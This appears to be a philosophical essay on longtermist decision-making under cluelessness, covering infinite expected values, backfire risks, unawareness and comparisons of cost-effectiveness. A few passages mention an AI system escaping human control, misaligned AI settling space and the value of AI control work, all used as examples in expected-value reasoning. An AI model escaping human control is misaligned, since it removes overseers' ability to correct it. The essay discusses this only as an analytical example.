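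But suppose that infinitely many of these lives would be worth +1 and infinitely many −1. There are then infinitely many changes of +0.01 and infinitely many of −0.01. If we add them alternately, the running total never gets above 0.01. If we add two positive changes for each negative one, the total grows without limit, and if we add two negative changes for each positive one, it falls without limit. The order is arbitrary, so we can't use Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle to compare survival with extinction, and the two might be incomparable. Their method therefore works better for choices such as what to eat for breakfast than for choices that affect whether humanity survives.

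A stronger principle might use the positions of lives in space and time to fix the order. But Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that limits what any such principle can do. If a ranking places a world higher when everyone in it is better off, and stays the same when finitely many people swap places, then it either leaves some infinite worlds unranked or has no explicit finite description. We could avoid the most speculative cases by ignoring very small probabilities, but they think this has worse problems than the infinite theories do.

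An expected value can be undefined even if every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution of this kind for the value of humanity's future. Suppose, for example, that the future could be worth +2 or −2 with a probability of 1/4 each, +4 or −4 with a probability of 1/8 each, +8 or −8 with a probability of 1/16 each, and so on. Each good outcome adds 1/2 to the expected value and each bad one subtracts 1/2, so the sum depends on the order in which they are added. If the future's value had such a distribution, no real choice would be better than any other on expected value theory alone.

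Limiting the comparison to 100,000 years avoids this problem if there are also limits on population size and on how good or bad a life can be. The expected value of the extra ten trillion lives is then finite, though we may still be unable to say whether it is positive.

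## From a bad outcome to an act that prevents it

Someone can be sure that early extinction is far worse than late extinction and still not know how to prevent it. If we can't tell whether an act makes early extinction more or less likely, a bigger loss from early extinction only makes a wrong guess more harmful.

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni separates the case for a goal from the case for an act, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. A goal has outcome robustness if moving towards it would do more good than harm, even after we allow for effects that are unusually hard to estimate or that nobody has discovered. An act has implementation robustness if, after we allow for the same kinds of effects, it moves the world towards the goal without causing other changes that outweigh the benefit.

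DiGiovanni's example of a goal that fails is making sure that humans, rather than misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give it), settle space. "Human civilisation" and "AI civilisation" each cover many possible civilisations, which could differ in many ways, including how they would treat any aliens they met. He thinks it is unclear which of the two would be better.

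His example of an act that may fail is work on AI safety, which could make AI companies complacent. Suppose a new safety method cuts the chance that an AI system escapes human control from 2% to 1%, and a reassured company releases three such systems instead of one. The chance that at least one escapes is then about 3%, half again as high as before, even though each system is safer. Even if safety work lowers the risk from AI, it might raise the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

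### A war that makes people careful

Schwitzgebel's story about nuclear war reverses the usual advice about extinction. In the story, the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it frightens any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Overall, the war raises humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3% (0.98^100) to 14.0% (0.95 × 0.981^100).

He compares humanity to a reckless teenage driver who learns to be careful only by nearly dying. He adds that waiting might be worse, because in 100 years our weapons could be so powerful that we would have only a 75% chance of surviving an all-out war. He isn't recommending a war, and he thinks we have no good way to evaluate such stories.

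But we can evaluate this one to some extent. The result depends on the assumption that the survivors stay careful for thousands of years.

| How long the survivors stay careful | Chance of surviving 10,000 years with the war |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 12.6% |
| 1,000 years | 12.7% |
| 5,000 years | 13.3% |
| 10,000 years | 14.0% |

The war improves humanity's chances only if its lesson lasts for slightly more than 5,000 years, about as long as writing has existed. How much more careful the survivors become matters less. If the lesson lasted the full 10,000 years, lowering the risk to just under 1.95% per century would be enough.

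The story also depends on the survivors learning the right lesson. They might instead distrust one another and build more weapons. If the risk rose to 2.1% per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 11.4%. If the two reactions are equally likely, the war lowers our chance from 13.3% to 12.7% on average. For the war to improve our chances, the survivors would have to be at least 73% likely to become more careful.

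The argument that a war could be beneficial is weaker than the ordinary view that we should prevent one. The 5% risk is immediate, while the benefit depends on a guess about how survivors would react and on people remembering the war for thousands of years. Preventing the war doesn't require anyone to remember it that long, but it does require an act that makes war less likely, and that can be hard to find.

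### One act, several lasting outcomes

An act that lowers the risk of extinction may also change the chances of other outcomes that would last just as long. If it makes a bad kind of survival more likely, the simple formula for comparing acts no longer holds.

Suppose early extinction is worth 0, a free future is worth 100 and a permanent tyranny is worth 10. A government is considering strict controls on biotechnology, which would require it to watch its citizens closely.

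| | Early extinction | Permanent tyranny | Free future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 2% | 5% | 93% | 93.5 |
| With controls | 1% | 7% | 92% | 92.7 |

The controls halve the risk of extinction but are still the worse choice. They make tyranny a larger share of the futures in which humanity survives, so the average value of survival falls from 95.4 to 93.6. The simple formula doesn't include this fall, so it would give the controls an advantage of almost 1.

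How much extra risk of tyranny we should accept depends on how bad the tyranny would be:

| Value of a permanent tyranny | Rise in its probability that cancels a one-point fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points |
| 0 | 1 point |
| −100 | 0.5 points |

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies a model with several lasting outcomes to AI control, meaning measures to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He considers futures in which AI systems, benevolent humans or malevolent humans lock in their values and then settle space, and groups all other possibilities into one category. He estimates that work on AI control might change the probability of the AI future by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and that of the benevolent human future by −0.5 to +1.

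To see what these ranges imply, suppose that the benevolent future is worth 100, the AI future 10 and the leftover category 50, and that the chance of the malevolent future doesn't change.

- If the AI future becomes 2 points less likely and the other two become 1 point more likely each, the work is worth −0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = +1.3.
- If the AI future becomes 1 point more likely and the other two become half a point less likely each, it is worth 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.65.

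DiGiovanni holds that one act is better than another only if it does better on every reasonable estimate, the rule Mogensen considered for imprecise credences. By that rule, we have no reason to prefer working on AI control to doing nothing.

DiGiovanni admits that he made up his numbers, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. They illustrate what follows if we are that uncertain, but they aren't evidence that we are. Greaves and MacAskill think we are less uncertain than that. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire.

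### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People have already thought of tyranny, complacency and war as dangers. Unawareness is a harder problem, because a choice may also depend on possibilities we can't even conceive of. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this with imaginary longtermists in the Middle Ages. The best way for them to help the future may have been to speed up the arrival of the scientific and industrial revolutions, but they probably wouldn't have thought of this. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

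In October 2025, Buhler argued in *On Cluelessness*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, that we are in much the same position. In his example, Lola is deciding whether to donate to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Over the very long run, her donation might matter mainly through its effects on ecosystems, wars over resources or which technologies become permanent. Many of these effects would work in ways that nobody has identified. Buhler calls unawareness "determinative" when the unknown possibilities determine whether an act is good or bad overall.

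Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness requires a deep change in how we calculate. All models leave out detail. They say overlooking a distinction that would have changed our decision is just like lacking a piece of information that would have changed it. What we should rationally do depends on what we have to go on. If some possibilities are missing from the model altogether, we can add a catch-all state, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". They also point out that overlooking the best option doesn't invalidate our assessment of the options we did consider.

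By this standard, the medieval longtermists could have been rational while doing terrible harm. That may be the right account of rationality, but it gives us no way to avoid a similar mistake.

The catch-all state is useful only if we can say how our acts would compare in it. Let *c* be its probability, and assume that neither act changes *c*. If one act is better than another by *A* in the states we have listed and by *D* in the catch-all, its total advantage is

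(1 − *c*) × *A* + *c* × *D*.

If *A* is 1, the advantage disappears at these values of *D*:

| Probability of the catch-all | Value of *D* that cancels an advantage of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | −99 |
| 10% | −9 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 90% | −0.11 |

We can ignore the catch-all when we choose a present for a friend, because *c* is small and *D* is unlikely to be a huge negative number. But *c* may be large when we try to improve the next 100,000 years, and Buhler objects that Greaves and MacAskill never explain how to estimate *D*.

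Setting *D* to zero needs a justification too. Buhler gives reasons on both sides. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms may tend to be larger than unforeseen benefits. But people may be biased towards inaction and so find it easier to think of arguments against doing something. These considerations are too different for us to assume that they cancel, so Lola faces complex cluelessness.

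Alternatively, we could assume that the unknown possibilities resemble the known ones. If we have thought of eight ways an act could help and two ways it could do harm, perhaps most of its unknown effects are good as well. DiGiovanni replies that the known possibilities are a biased sample. We hear about them from particular friends and books, and we look harder for some than for others. If we were four times as likely to notice a good effect as a bad one, we would expect this eight-to-two split even if good and bad effects were equally common. If we were eight times as likely, the same split would suggest that two thirds of all the effects were bad. Nobody knows how large this bias is, or even its direction.

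Past decisions might offer better evidence. The economists Grant and Quiggin propose estimating the value of unforeseen consequences from how they turned out in similar cases. But nobody has observed what a decision did to the world 100,000 years later. Buhler discusses Brian Tomasik's suggestion that an altruist in 1800 could have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. Buhler doubts we know even this, and says that if we did, a good record over two centuries still wouldn't tell us much about the far future.

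Buhler describes a hypothetical discovery that would help. Suppose we learned that civilisations that would do more harm than good nearly always die out before they industrialise. Ours has industrialised, so we could expect it to do more good than harm, even without knowing how it would do so. No one has made such a discovery, but the example shows that a single fact could sometimes outweigh many unknown details.

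The debate is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays, which did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so this is weak evidence that the critiques failed.

The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, argues that we can rule out some acts even if we can't rank any pair of the alternatives in front of us. Suppose that there are two reasonable ways to value the unknown effects, and that three acts score as follows:

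| | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

No single act beats another on both valuations. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B beats C on both, so we shouldn't choose C. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, called this "a really neat argument", but objected that an act could be best on one valuation and terrible on another. Passing Thornley's test therefore supports an act only weakly.

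### A short path and a branching one

Early extinction would happen within 30 years, so whether an act makes it less likely is mostly a question about the next 30 years. Such questions are much easier than most questions about the long run, and even medieval people could sometimes answer them. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas for 30 days. Nobody there knew that bacteria cause plague, but isolating infected travellers can protect a city without that knowledge. It is far harder to say whether the policy made Europe's later history better.

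Deflecting an asteroid on a known collision course is an unusually clear way to prevent extinction. Astronomers calculate the asteroid's path, a spacecraft slightly changes the asteroid's speed, and astronomers check whether it will now miss Earth. If they find the asteroid early enough, they can try again. NASA tested the method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which measurably changed its orbit. People's reactions to the mission don't affect the asteroid's path, and a failed attempt would usually leave us no worse off.

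The case is clearest if the asteroid would certainly kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a collision with one at least 10 kilometres wide has only a 1% chance of causing extinction. In the other 99% of cases, some people would survive, and somebody could argue, as in Schwitzgebel's story, that the disaster would make them more careful. We should still deflect the asteroid, since it could kill billions of people, but the long-run comparison is less simple.

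By comparison, trying to persuade the United States government to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously could backfire. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, also by Buhler, lists several ways this and similar efforts could do so. The government might become more afraid of Russia and readier to retaliate. A bigger budget for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might take attention away from AI. Rival countries might see it as part of a plan to pressure them, and respond by putting their own weapons on a more dangerous footing.

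The main problem with the nuclear campaign is that a small error in estimating its effects could hide that it does more harm than good, not that it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid has an 80% chance of removing a danger and a 1% chance of creating an equally large one. Even if the chance of backfiring were 10%, deflection would still be clearly worthwhile. Now suppose that the nuclear campaign has a 5% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 4% chance of raising it by the same amount. If the chance of backfiring were instead 6%, the campaign would do harm in expectation, and nobody can estimate such chances to within one or two percentage points.

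Tony, the passenger who explains these dangers in the story, seems too pessimistic in thinking that we lose the ability to judge our acts before we reach any choice that real people face. We can list ways an act could backfire without knowing how likely any of them is, and real acts vary widely in how many reactions they depend on. A lock that stops an officer from launching a missile without permission depends on fewer reactions than a campaign to change a government's attitude does. Leaders who trust the locks might keep more missiles ready to fire, but we still have a much better chance of judging whether the locks help than whether the campaign does.

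Unfortunately, acts with clear effects don't always have large ones. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 and had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^−16 per $100. Much less risk remains. They cite an estimate that the chance of a collision with an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide in the next 100 years is one in 150 million, and they assume that if we saw one coming, our efforts would cut the resulting risk of extinction by 5%. If early extinction would cost the example's ten trillion lives, finding all the remaining asteroids of that size is worth

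(1 / 150,000,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10^13 ≈ 33 lives,

at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. If astronomers had already found one on a collision course, the first factor would be 1, and trying to stop it would be worth 5 billion lives.

Greaves and MacAskill use much larger estimates of the future population. These are their figures adjusted to ten trillion lives:

| Use of money | Expected lives saved per $100 |
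|---|---|
| Bednets, counting near-term effects only | 0.025 |
| Asteroid search up to 2012 | 0.005 |
| Further search for asteroids at least 10 km wide | 0.000003 |
| Stronger health systems to prevent pandemics | 0.002 |
| AI safety research and policy | 10 |

With a future this size, AI safety is the only one of these acts that does better than the bednets, and it is also the hardest to evaluate. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

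On those figures, $1 billion lowers the total risk by one in 100,000. If the spending also made companies complacent, and this raised the risk by more than one in 100,000, it would do more harm than good. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse. That is plausible, but a higher chance of success isn't enough if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. For example, spending that had a 2% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 1% chance of raising it by three times as much would make extinction more likely overall.
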